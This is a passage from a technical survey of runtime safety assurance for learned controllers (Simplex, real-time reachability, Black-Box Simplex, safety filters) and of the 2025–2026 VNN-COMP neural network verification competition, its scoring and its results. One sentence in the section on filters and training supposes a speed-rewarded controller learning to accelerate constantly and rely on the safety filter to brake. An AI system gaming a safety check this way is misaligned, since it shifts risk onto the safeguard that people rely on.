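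The resulting region is an ellipsoid, which cannot fill a box of permitted states. The largest ellipse in a square covers 79 percent of it, but the largest ellipsoid in an eight-dimensional box covers only 1.6 percent. Some of the states outside the ellipsoid are unrecoverable, but others may be harmless.

Bak's earlier work replaced the ellipsoid with a reachability computation. In *Sandboxing controllers for cyber-physical systems*, Bak, Manamcheri and colleagues (2011) proposed a verified wrapper for controllers too large or too poorly documented to verify. They modeled the plant and its safety controller as a hybrid automaton, so that a reachability tool could look for the states that might lead to an unsafe one. All other states are recoverable. In *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2021) extended the idea to plants with random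 disturbances. If those disturbances have no upper limit, such a wrapper can guarantee safety only with some probability.

An offline analysis has to cover every state the plant might visit, and the command the advanced controller will give in each state isn't known in advance. An online analysis starts from one measured state and one known command but has to finish within milliseconds.

### When a braking car has to switch

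A car drives towards a wall at 20 meters per second. Its safety controller brakes at 5 meters per second squared, so the car needs v²/10 meters to stop from speed v. R contains every state whose distance d to the wall is at least v²/10. The advanced controller can accelerate at up to 3 meters per second squared. The control period and the reaction time are 0.1 seconds each.

In this example R has a simple formula. To imitate a harder problem, suppose the engineers found only the smaller region d ≥ 3v, which is inside R for speeds up to 30 meters per second. The table shows the shortest distance at which each rule still leaves the advanced controller in control.

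| Rule | Command assumed for the next 0.2 s | Shortest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, region d ≥ 3v | full acceleration | 65.9 m |
| Offline, exact region | full acceleration | 46.5 m |
| Online, car holding its speed | the actual command | 44.0 m |
| Online, car already braking at 2 m/s² | the actual command | 42.4 m |

In the third row, the car travels 4 meters in 0.2 seconds and then needs 40 meters to stop. The conservative offline rule intervenes almost 22 meters earlier, so the advanced controller drives for more than a second less. Most of this difference comes from the shape of the region, and only 2.5 meters from not knowing the command.

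### Boxes that grow face by face

An online check needs a reachability method that can return a valid result whenever the deadline arrives. Bak and colleagues adapted *face-lifting*, which encloses the possible states in a box. For each face, the program finds the fastest rate at which any nearby state could move outward, then moves the face at that rate for a short time step. The new box contains every state the plant can reach in that step, and the next step starts from it.

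The program begins with large time steps, which give a crude result quickly. If time remains, it halves the step and starts again. For the car braking from 20 meters per second, it assumes that the car moves through each step at the speed it had when the step began, because that is its highest speed in the step.

| Round | Time step | Boxes | Largest possible braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 4 | 50 m |
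| 2 | 0.5 s | 8 | 45 m |
| 3 | 0.25 s | 16 | 42.5 m |
| 4 | 0.125 s | 32 | 41.25 m |

The true stopping distance is 40 meters. If 43 meters remain when braking begins, the program can't rule out a crash until the third round. If time ran out after the second round, the safety controller would take over needlessly. The program never wrongly reports "safe", because each round produces an over-approximation.

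Boxes don't capture the relationships between variables, as in the spring example, but over a second or so this usually loses little precision, and it keeps the program simple. The program is a standalone C package with no recursion or dynamic memory, so it runs on small embedded processors.

The prediction also needs an end point, because a state is recoverable only if the safety controller can keep the plant safe for all future time. Bak and colleagues combined the online and offline methods. Their program predicts the plant's motion under the safety controller until every possible state is inside a Lyapunov region computed in advance, where the plant stays safe permanently. For an upright pendulum balanced by a motor of limited strength, they reported a usable region more than twice as large as the earlier approach's.

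### Four learned drivers on a race car

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers* (2022), Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested the method on the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale race car. They modeled its motion with four variables (two for position, plus speed and heading) and fitted the model's constants to recorded drives. Twenty times a second, a learned controller chooses a steering angle while the throttle holds a constant speed. The check then has 25 milliseconds to predict the car's positions over the next second and compare them with the walls and obstacles. It starts with 10 boxes and doubles the number each round.

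The check uses only the steering angle, so the size of the network that chose it doesn't matter. Musau and colleagues used this to compare four very different controllers. Two imitate a conventional path-tracking program, and two were trained with reinforcement learning to make fast progress around the track. All four trained on an empty track at 1 meter per second. In the simulated tests, the team placed six traffic cones at random. The table shows the percentage of time each controller kept control.

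| Controller | Input | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 1.6 million parameters | camera image | 78 | 54 | 38 |
| Imitation, under 5,000 parameters | 9 laser distances | 83 | 61 | 33 |
| Reinforcement, same small network | 9 laser distances | 43 | 13 | 9 |
| Reinforcement, one weight matrix | 271 laser distances | 67 | 46 | 27 |

The car hit something in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs, including those without cones. The two imitation controllers had 53 of these collisions at 1.5 meters per second, in about 22 percent of their runs at that speed, compared with 3 percent of all other runs. Musau and colleagues attribute them to the simulator's friction model, which differs from the real car's friction, and eliminated them by predicting farther ahead.

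The program needs a longer prediction because it never simulates the safety controller. It only tests whether the car would hit anything if it held its current steering and speed for one second. This one-second horizon replaces the recoverable region, and Musau and colleagues chose it from the time the car took to stop. It suits only a limited range of speeds. For the car that brakes at 5 meters per second squared, a one-second horizon would trigger the switch v meters from the wall at speed v, while the car needs 0.2v + v²/10 meters to stop. One second is enough up to 8 meters per second, but at 20 meters per second the switch would come 20 meters from the wall and the car needs 44.

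Holding the command fixed also causes false alarms. A slight turn may be right for a twentieth of a second but lead into a wall if held for a full second, even though the controller would have straightened the wheels long before then. False alarms mattered most on the real track, which was less than a meter wide for most of its length. The car had no collisions in 80 runs there, but the learned controllers drove it only 9 to 26 percent of the time, so the result is stronger evidence about the safety controller than about the learned ones.

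Musau and colleagues would also like to predict the controller's later commands. For the camera network, this requires predicting the images it will receive, as ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues did offline for the taxiing aircraft.

### Meeting the deadline

On the car's own computer, an Nvidia Jetson TX2, the check took 9 to 11 milliseconds on average with the 25-millisecond budget. The check took about as long for the camera network as for the small ones. The camera network was too demanding for the Jetson, so the team ran all the learned controllers on a separate computer.

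The check missed its deadline in at most 0.07 percent of cases with the 25-millisecond budget and in 0.5 to 1.7 percent with the 10-millisecond budget. These measured rates don't guarantee that the next run will finish on time. The software ran on ordinary Linux, which can delay a program at any moment, and the longest run observed for one controller averaged 32 milliseconds. Before each round, the program estimates whether it has time to finish, and that estimate can be wrong. The narrow track also shortened the average run time, because a round stops as soon as a box touches a wall.

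Engineers who certify time-critical systems want a proven upper limit on running time. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, modified the algorithm so that a single number sets its precision and thereby limits its running time. A controller could then choose the precision that fits the time left. Their smallest proven limit was 32.9 milliseconds on an Infineon microprocessor. That would fit within the race car's 50-millisecond control period, but not within the 25 milliseconds that Musau and colleagues allowed.

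### Racing against other cars

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, added moving opponents. The check predicts that each opponent will keep its present speed and direction, computes the opponent's reachable set, and treats it as an obstacle. The team tested the camera network and two conventional controllers. *Pure pursuit* follows the center line and ignores obstacles, while the *disparity extender*, which won an F1/10 race in 2019, steers into the widest gap. Each controller drove 60 one-minute simulated races with Simplex and 60 without. The races covered three speeds and two different numbers of cars, with and without cones.

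| Controller | Races with a collision, without Simplex | With Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Disparity extender | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Simplex clearly helped the two controllers that drove badly on their own. The disparity extender collided more often with Simplex, according to Musau and colleagues' results for individual settings, although they write that its collisions fell. All ten of its collisions under Simplex happened at 0.5 meters per second in the races with fewer cars, a setting in which it had never collided on its own.

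They don't explain this. One possible cause is the safety controller, a slower version of the disparity extender that drives at no more than 0.3 meters per second and stops if anything comes within half a meter. The opponents drive at 0.5 meters per second, so a car that slows down in front of them may be hit from behind. Musau and colleagues didn't verify this controller, and they state that their architecture as a whole therefore carries no guarantee, although the reachability algorithm does.

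Predicting much farther ahead removed the remaining collisions, but the safety controller then drove far more of the time. Even a very long horizon can't cover every case. If another car suddenly swerves into the path, every possible command may lead to a crash. Motion planning researchers call this an *inevitable collision state*. Ruling out such states would require predicting the other cars' behavior with no time limit.

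### Errors in the model and the state estimate

The prediction's accuracy depends on the model's. Musau and colleagues validated their model by its average squared error, which, like the 0.6-meter average for the underwater vehicle, doesn't limit the error in any single case. The reachability algorithm can compensate by accepting intervals instead of single values for the model's constants, the disturbances and the car's position. The prediction is then sound if the true values are inside the intervals.

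Wider intervals produce larger boxes and more switches. Musau and colleagues measured this with the camera network in more than 6,000 one-minute simulations. The check used the car's exact position in one series and a particle filter in the other. A particle filter represents the position by many weighted guesses, and the check had to cover all of them. The table shows the percentage of time the camera network kept control.

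| Uncertainty in the model's constants | Exact position | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | 77 |
| 10% | 80 | 73 |
| 20% | 63 | 58 |
| 30% | 45 | 42 |
| 40% | 37 | 18 |
| 45% | 38 | 2 |

Model uncertainty of up to about 10 percent has little effect, so an engineer can include a reasonable safety margin. At 45 percent with an estimated position, the total area of the predicted boxes was 240 times as large as without model uncertainty, and the safety controller drove almost all the time. Uncertainty about the opponents' positions and speeds mattered less, because it affects the check only when another car is near.

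### When nobody can verify the safety controller

For a nonlinear plant, a verified safety controller can be as hard to build as the system it protects. Black-Box Simplex, an architecture developed by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, does not require one. Its decision module instead keeps a verified *plan*, a finite list of commands whose last entry the plant repeats forever. A plan is *permanently safe* if the plant stays safe throughout, including during the endless repetition.

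In every control period, the system does the following.

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. An unverified planner adds further commands to it, making a complete plan.
3. The decision module checks whether the plan is permanently safe. If it is, the plan replaces the stored one. If it isn't, or the check takes too long, the stored plan stays.
4. The plant executes the first command of the stored plan, and the decision module removes that command from the list.

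Suppose the car from the earlier example is 45 meters from the wall at 20 meters per second, with a control period of 0.1 seconds and no reaction time. The advanced controller always commands a constant speed. The planner adds braking to a standstill, so the whole plan takes 2 + 40 = 42 meters. The decision module accepts this plan at 45 meters and again at 43. At 41 meters it rejects the new plan, so the car executes the rest of the old one, which is to brake, and stops one meter from the wall. A bug in the planner would affect only the timing of the braking, because the car never executes an unchecked plan.

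Mehmood and colleagues prove safety by induction. If the stored plan is permanently safe at the start, and the decision module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, the plant is always safe. A decision module that rejected every new plan would also meet these conditions, so they prove a second theorem about performance. The advanced controller never loses control if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the planner always finds one, and the decision module always recognizes it as safe.

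This design also reduces the harm from missed deadlines, because the system falls back to a plan that has already passed if a check finishes late. However, the decision module and the model it uses must both be correct. Mehmood and colleagues consider an accurate model a reasonable requirement, because offline control theory needs one too. If the plant has no disturbances, the decision module can check a plan by simulating it once. If there are disturbances, it needs online reachability.

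The harder requirement is a safe state in which the plant can stay. A car can pull over and a drone can land, although a stationary car isn't always safe when it has opponents, as in Musau and colleagues' work. Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in midair, so Mehmood and colleagues have them fly in circles that don't intersect. In their simulation, neural networks steer 15 F-16s across a circle towards the opposite side. Without checks, two of the aircraft collide. With the checked plans, all 15 cross in a roundabout-like pattern and stay 1,500 feet apart.

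### Switching back

The original Simplex design leaves largely unspecified when the advanced controller should regain control. If it returns as soon as one command passes the check, the two controllers may alternate many times a second, which can make the plant unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. The usual remedy is a *dwell time*, a minimum wait before control returns. Musau and colleagues required 25 safe commands in a row in their first set of experiments and 30 in the second, or about a second and a half.

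The wait can be much longer, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), where the dwell time was 12.45 seconds. The paper describes a path-following controller trained with reinforcement learning. Simplex kept it within 0.9 meters of the path as planned, and the team also ran it on a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot. However, each intervention left the slower safety controller in charge for a long time, which lowered the average speed. The team expects that enlarging the advanced controller's region would help. It also suggests limiting the average rate of switching instead of imposing a fixed wait, though this would require closer monitoring.

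Black-Box Simplex has no waiting period. Alternating between old and new plans can't endanger the plant, because every plan has passed the check to its end, but it can make the motion jerky.

### Filters and training

The Air Force Research Laboratory works on a broader class of methods, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces as *safety filters*. Simplex is a filter that either passes a command or replaces it entirely, while other filters change the command only as much as safety requires. Suppose the car is 43 meters from the wall at 20 meters per second, again with 0.2 seconds before the brakes can respond, and the advanced controller commands full acceleration. Simplex would brake at 5 meters per second squared. A minimal filter would brake at 1.2, just enough for the car to remain recoverable. The ride is smoother, but the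 filter has to solve an optimization problem in every control period.

Running such a filter during training lets the controller explore without crashing, which makes training on real hardware possible, but the controller may come to rely on the corrections. A controller rewarded for speed could learn to command full acceleration all the time and rely on the filter to brake. Musau and colleagues trained their controllers without a filter, which caused a different problem. The small network trained by reinforcement learning took turns so aggressively that it kept control only 11 percent of the time, even on an empty track at its training speed.

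*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that retrains a neural controller when the decision module overrules it. The safety controller takes over during retraining, and then the system returns control to the network. The paper demonstrates this on a rover that crosses an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas. An offline proof about the network would no longer apply once its weights changed, but the decision module's check still applies because it doesn't depend on the weights.

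## How these groups came to run VNN-COMP, and how their tools scored

In most comparisons between verifiers, the developers of one of the tools choose the problems, the time limits and the computer. Sometimes they also run their own version of a rival's method, as Tran and colleagues did with zonotopes. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, instead runs every tool on the same problems, on machines that cost the same to rent. Johnson and Bak both help organize it and enter tools.

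### From a workshop to a yearly competition

The VNN-COMP site counts eight years of the event, starting in 2019, while the yearly reports count from 2020 and call the 2026 edition the seventh. The site's list includes VNN 2019, a workshop at the spring symposia of AAAI, the main American association for artificial intelligence research, and names 2020 as the inaugural competition. VNN-COMP ranks its tools, unlike ARCH-COMP, which added its category for neural network controllers in 2019.

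Johnson and Bak are the only two people who co-wrote all six competition reports from 2021 to 2026, and they were general chairs in 2026. Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University, first author on the 2019 survey of verification algorithms, co-wrote the first three.

VNN-COMP grew between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew, leaving seven tools and 25 sets of problems. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 30 sets of problems and 13 tools from 11 teams, with Vanderbilt and Stony Brook each entering two tools. MathWorks and SafeIntelligence paid for the computing.

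The NNV3 paper credits a DARPA contract that the acknowledgments of the 2026 report list under the ANSR program.

### How a tool earns points

A *case* consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a *benchmark* is a set of related cases. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer. One wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones, so guessing gains points only if more than 93.75 percent of the guesses are right.

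The person who proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each case, and the total for a benchmark should stay within six hours. The ACAS Xu cases get 116 seconds each. The organizers dropped the time bonus in 2025, so finishing a case early earns no extra points. They also measure each tool's startup time and adjust its time limits to account for it. NNV takes 8.2 seconds to start, no doubt partly because it has to launch MATLAB, and nnenum takes 0.9.

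Each team picks one of three rented Amazon machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor (GPU), another has 32 processors and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the third has 8 processors and an older GPU. In 2026, no team chose the third.

The organizers then convert points into a score for each benchmark. The tool with the most points scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points. A negative total counts as zero. On ACAS Xu, for example, nnenum solved 183 of 186 cases and gave one wrong answer, so it had 1,830 − 150 = 1,680 points. The best tools had 1,860, so nnenum scored 90.3.

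This scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, regardless of size. safeNLP, which tests small networks that classify sentences, has 1,080 cases, almost a third of the 3,373 in the main track. Cersyve, which covers safety certificates for controllers, has 12. One Cersyve case is therefore worth 8.3 points in the final score, compared with about 0.09 for a safeNLP case. On Cersyve, nnenum gave three right answers and one wrong answer, which reduced its score from 25 to zero.

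The main track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participating tool teams voted for. The rest go into an "extended" track with its own ranking.

### When nobody can show that an answer is wrong

The organizers don't know the right answer for most cases. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organizers run the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, the tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. A tool is therefore penalized for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

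On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 cases and got the full score. αβ-CROWN proved 123, and no other tool proved more than 111. ACT may have a method that suits these networks, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track and finished tenth. No tool found a violation in any of the 200 cases, so there was no counterexample to contradict ACT's proofs. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples and warned that the remaining ones might not reveal unsound verifiers. Without ACT's result, αβ-CROWN would have scored 100 on this benchmark instead of 61.5, though the leading tools would have ranked in the same order.

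SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, earns points the same way, but openly. It samples the network, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports "holds" if those extremes are safe. Das describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On LinearizeNN, a benchmark taken from the study of the taxiing aircraft, SobolBox solved all 60 cases and got the same 100 points as the sound tools. On cGAN, which tests networks that generate images, it lost 300 points for two wrong answers and ended with zero.

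The scoring also treats NNV's conformal verdicts, which are only probabilistic, the same as proofs. Judging by the scores for image networks below, this probably affected NNV's place in 2026.

Two benchmarks are designed to detect unsound tools. SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, turns 3-SAT problems into ReLU networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof that verification is NP-complete. Manino generated 50 problems with a solution and 50 without, so he knows the right verdict for each. SoundnessBench, from the αβ-CROWN team, contains counterexamples hidden so that the usual search methods rarely find them. Testing on it revealed one wrong answer from αβ-CROWN.

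### Organizers who enter tools

The rules in the 2026 report include no special provision for organizers' own tools, so any protection against favoritism comes from the general procedure. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, teams had to finalize their tools' settings before the organizers published the final test cases. Benchmark proposers supply a script that generates the cases from a random seed, so nobody can prepare for the exact cases. The organizers run every tool with the same automated system and publish the result files and scoring scripts. In 2026 they also released the evaluation system, so any team can test a submission on its own server.

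In 2026, Johnson and Bak were general chairs, and four other people were in charge of the evaluation. Those four have also worked on verifiers. Tobias Ladner and Lukas Koller develop CORA, Konstantin Kaulen entered a tool called SuperSimple, and Christopher Brix co-authored one of the methods inside αβ-CROWN. The field is small, so most people who know enough to run the competition also have a tool in it.

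A team could gain more by proposing benchmarks that suit its tool. The αβ-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track, one of them with outside collaborators. But αβ-CROWN's whole lead came from the other 17, where it got the full score every time. On its team's seven, it scored 643.9 out of 700, slightly less than the runner-up's 646.1. Bak's group proposed three benchmarks, including one on VGG16, a large image classifier. nnenum solved none of the 18 VGG16 cases, and αβ-CROWN solved all of them.

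### VNN-LIB and the 2026 changes

Since 2021, every network in the competition has come in the ONNX format and every property in a format called VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB is a subset of SMT-LIB, the language of general-purpose constraint solvers such as Z3. A file describes a counterexample, and the tool has to decide whether one exists. For the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, this file asks whether the output can reach 2.6:

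```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1))
(assert (<= X_0 1))
(assert (>= X_1 -1))
(assert (<= X_1 1))
(assert (>= Y_0 2.6))
```

The right answer is "unsat" (unsatisfiable), meaning that no counterexample exists and the property holds. If 2.6 were replaced by 2, the right answer would be "sat", along with a counterexample such as the input (1, 0).

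Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the field has concentrated on fast algorithms and neglected language support. Johnson is a co-author, as are developers of rival verifiers. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no exact syntax definition and no standard parser, so every team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. The format also could not express a relation between two networks or two runs of the same network.

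Benchmark proposers worked around these limits by changing the networks. The power-grid benchmark needs sines and cosines to state its physical constraints, so its proposers built those functions into the network. For LinearizeNN, ArjomandBigdeli and Bak added a connection from input to output. Such changes make the network harder to analyze and can introduce mistakes.

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, types, nonlinear operations and support for several networks in one property. It has parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. All benchmarks in the main track were available in both versions 1.0 and 2.0, and four benchmarks in the extended track used only version 2.0. One of these four, "isomorphic ACAS Xu", apparently compares pairs of networks, which Teuber and colleagues had adapted nnenum to do in 2021. αβ-CROWN settled all 50 of its cases, PyRAT (a zonotope-based verifier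 from CEA, the French atomic energy commission) settled 40, and neither NNV nor nnenum settled any.

The stricter check on counterexamples also dates from 2026. If a counterexample reaches the unsafe region only because of the tolerance allowed on the output, it doesn't count against a tool that claims a proof. This rule seems to have affected the results for a cruise control benchmark. αβ-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 cases and found violations in the other 16, while PyRAT found 17 violations. The two must have disagreed on at least one case, yet neither lost points. PyRAT probably found a counterexample so close to the boundary that its status depends on rounding.

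### NNV and nnenum in the rankings

The table lists the main-track rankings of the tools that took part in 2025 and of the two newcomers from Vanderbilt and Stony Brook.

| Tool | 2025 (7 tools) | 2026 (13 tools) |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck (Stony Brook) | – | 2 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 |
| NNV (Vanderbilt) | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 |
| n2v (Vanderbilt) | – | 8 |
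| nnenum (Stony Brook) | 6 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 |

NNV and nnenum scored close together in 2025, and they would have traded places under an alternative scoring method that Kaulen and colleagues tried. In 2026 nnenum fell to eleventh place, but five of the tools above it were newcomers, and it kept its position among the seven tools that returned. It was still far from its standing in 2020, when it beat every other tool on ACAS Xu.

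αβ-CROWN, which has finished first every year since 2021, uses *branch and bound*, which splits a problem in two whenever the bound on it is too loose. nnenum's refinement follows the same outline, but αβ-CROWN gets its bounds mostly without linear programs.

For example, the triangles around the neurons in the two-neuron network gave y ≤ 2.25 + 1.125α₁ + 0.125α₂, where the inputs α₁ and α₂ are each between −1 and 1. Adding the absolute values of the coefficients to the constant gives the maximum, 3.5, without an LP.

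A split adds a constraint, and the sum over the box ignores it. On the piece where z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, the output is α₁ − α₂. This reaches 2 on the box but only 1.5 on the piece itself, because α₁ + α₂ can't exceed −0.5 there. The method β-CROWN brings the constraint back with a weight w, which its developers call β. Since z₁ = 0.5 + α₁ + α₂ is never positive on this piece, subtracting w·z₁ can't lower the result for any w ≥ 0. Therefore

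y ≤ α₁ − α₂ − w(0.5 + α₁ + α₂) = (1 − w)α₁ − (1 + w)α₂ − 0.5w.

For w between 0 and 1, the largest value over the box is (1 − w) + (1 + w) − 0.5w = 2 − 0.5w. The bound is 2 at w = 0 and 1.5 at w = 1, which is exact. The program finds a good weight by gradient steps. Every weight gives a valid bound, apart from rounding, so the program can stop whenever the bound is good enough. The α in the tool's name refers to a similar adjustment of the lower line under each unstable neuron, whose slope can be anything from 0 to 1.

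All of this consists of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do for many pieces at once, whereas an LP solver on a processor core works on one star at a time. For example, on property φ2 for ACAS Xu network 4-2, the case with 484,555 paths, nnenum took 68 seconds on 64 virtual processors in 2026, and αβ-CROWN took 3.9 seconds that year.

The GPU is only part of the explanation. PyRAT took third place in 2025 on the machine without one. SuperSimple, which Kaulen wrote as a deliberately minimal baseline, also ran without a GPU in 2026. It first searches for a counterexample by *projected gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves the input to bring the output closer to a violation. Then it tries bound propagation without splitting. It solved 1,551 cases, while nnenum solved 1,378. Bounds that are quick to compute and a good search for counterexamples evidently matter even without a GPU.

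### The 2026 scores

The table shows the main track. The last column counts answers that the organizers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Violations | Marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | αβ-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
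| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

In the extended track, αβ-CROWN had 600.0 points, Vibecheck 574.0, PyRAT 478.0, NNV 271.3, n2v 178.0 and CORA 158.0.

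The penalties changed at least one place in the ranking. Without those for its 94 wrong answers, NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, would have had about 1,866 points and finished ahead of PyRAT.

According to its developer, David Shriver, Agate's 955 penalties came largely from a last-minute bug that made the program write invalid counterexamples. The penalty column therefore counts both false proofs and correct verdicts that came with an invalid counterexample file.

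The scores on individual benchmarks show which kinds of problems suit the star-set tools. The second column gives how many inputs the networks take, and a dash means the tool has no result.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Vibecheck | NNV | n2v | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN (taxiing aircraft) | 4 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 100 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 100 | 95.2 | 63.4 | 90.3 |
| Collins RUL (equipment life) | 400–800 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
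| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 100 | 83.2 | 74.5 | 2.9 |
| SAT ReLU | 2–100 | 100 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 31.0 |
| CORA (small images) | 784 or 3,072 | 100 | 68.4 | 95.4 | 14.5 |
| CIFAR100 (color images) | 3,072 | 98.8 | 65.6 | 20.0 | – |

nnenum remains strong when few inputs vary. (In the Collins benchmark, the robustness properties let only 2 to 16 inputs change, even though the networks take hundreds.) It proved all 139 safe ACAS Xu cases, as did αβ-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. On φ3 and φ4 it usually took less than a second and was often the fastest of all. On φ1, with its larger input set, it took up to 78 seconds, and αβ-CROWN rarely more than 3.

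safeNLP looks like an easy benchmark for nnenum, because each network has only 128 hidden neurons. But it has 30 inputs, so the neurons' boundaries can cut the input set into vastly more regions than five inputs allow, and each case has a limit of 20 seconds. nnenum left 185 of the 1,080 cases unanswered.

nnenum is also weak at finding counterexamples. In the CORA benchmark, n2v found 126 violations and nnenum found one. Several other tools begin with a quick attack on the network. nnenum finds violations mainly by following stars to the output, which takes far too long on networks with seven layers of 250 neurons. If it had also found the 126 violations, it would have scored about 97 on this benchmark instead of 14.5.

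The difference between attack and enumeration is just as clear for φ7. Reluplex failed to solve it in 2017, and nnenum took 99 minutes in 2020. In 2026 six tools, including NNV, found a violation in less than eight seconds, while nnenum ran out of time.

### NNV's fifth place and its successor

NNV finished 94 points ahead of CORA because of two image-classification benchmarks, CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, where it reported 173 proofs. The networks are residual, with 17 or more convolutional layers, and every pixel can vary. The benchmarks' proposers had already removed the cases that CROWN's basic bounds can prove. Sound star-set methods could hardly prove the remaining cases in 100 seconds on CPUs, since NNV proved nothing even on the much smaller networks of the CORA benchmark. The 173 verdicts therefore probably come from the conformal mode, the only part of NNV that uses the GPU.

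If so, they are weaker than the proofs the other tools were searching for. No other tool refuted any of the 173 verdicts. Without them, NNV would have scored about 1,046 and finished sixth, just behind CORA.

n2v, the second entry from Vanderbilt, is a successor to NNV in Python. Samuel Sasaki and his colleagues rewrote the tool for PyTorch, the library in which most researchers train their networks, so that more of them would use it. It needs no paid license, whereas NNV requires MATLAB. It offers exact and approximate star sets, zonotopes, simple boxes and the conformal mode, and it sends its LPs in batches to HiGHS, a free solver.

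In its first year, n2v found more violations than NNV (1,045 against 963) but produced far fewer proofs (632 against 1,028). n2v searches for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, which evidently works better than NNV's method of running the network on a fixed number of samples. On TinyImageNet, n2v found 35 violations and NNV found 10. n2v's reachability code still appears to be behind NNV's. On ACAS Xu, where a mature star-set program should do well, n2v proved only 80 of the 139 safe cases, while NNV proved 130.

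### The 58 answers that nnenum got wrong

Of the 58 answers for which nnenum lost points, 54 were on safeNLP, two on a benchmark of malware classifiers, one on Cersyve and one on ACAS Xu. The published counts don't separate false proofs from bad counterexamples, so the cause is unclear.

The more serious possibility is that nnenum returned a false "holds" because an LP solver wrongly reported a thin set as empty. It may instead have found a real violation but reported a point slightly outside the permitted inputs, which would be harmless. An LP solution usually lies on the edge of the feasible set, so the solver's tolerance can put it just outside, and the 2026 check no longer accepts such points.

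The ACAS Xu case slightly favors the harmless explanation. It tests φ2, and seven other tools found a violation in it. In 2020, nnenum settled φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks without contradicting any other tool, so it would be odd if the same kind of search now produced a false proof. But nnenum has changed since 2020, and one case is weak evidence about the 54 on safeNLP.

The penalties reduced nnenum's score on safeNLP from 77.9 to 2.9, but they didn't change its overall place. Without any of the 58 penalties, it would have had about 617 points in total, still fewer than ACT's 650.

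### Vibecheck

The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, also came from Bak's group. Doug Wehbe and Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software that people make by telling an AI model what they want instead of writing the code themselves. Bak published an account of the work, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*, in July 2026.

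Vibecheck combines most of the techniques in the field, including bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, the slope adjustment from α-CROWN and mixed-integer programming, which extends linear programming by requiring some variables to be whole numbers. For splitting, it uses a branch-and-bound solver on the GPU that Wehbe and Bak call "maybe new". Star sets are one of several components, and the ranking does not show how much they contribute.

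Vibecheck solved 3,108 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, and αβ-CROWN solved 3,164. Vibecheck scored 100 on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. One of these was LSNC-ReLU, which tests the stability of a learned flight controller. Vibecheck and αβ-CROWN solved all 80 of its cases, and no other tool solved more than nine. Vibecheck was clearly behind on the traffic-sign networks (22 violations against 36), on the comparison of ACAS Xu networks (38 cases against 50), and on a set of image classifiers that Kaulen had picked to be hard for αβ-CROWN (33 cases against 38).

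On Kaulen's set, the two tools found eleven violations each but not the same eleven, so running both would have found more violations than running either one alone. Their total scores don't show such differences.

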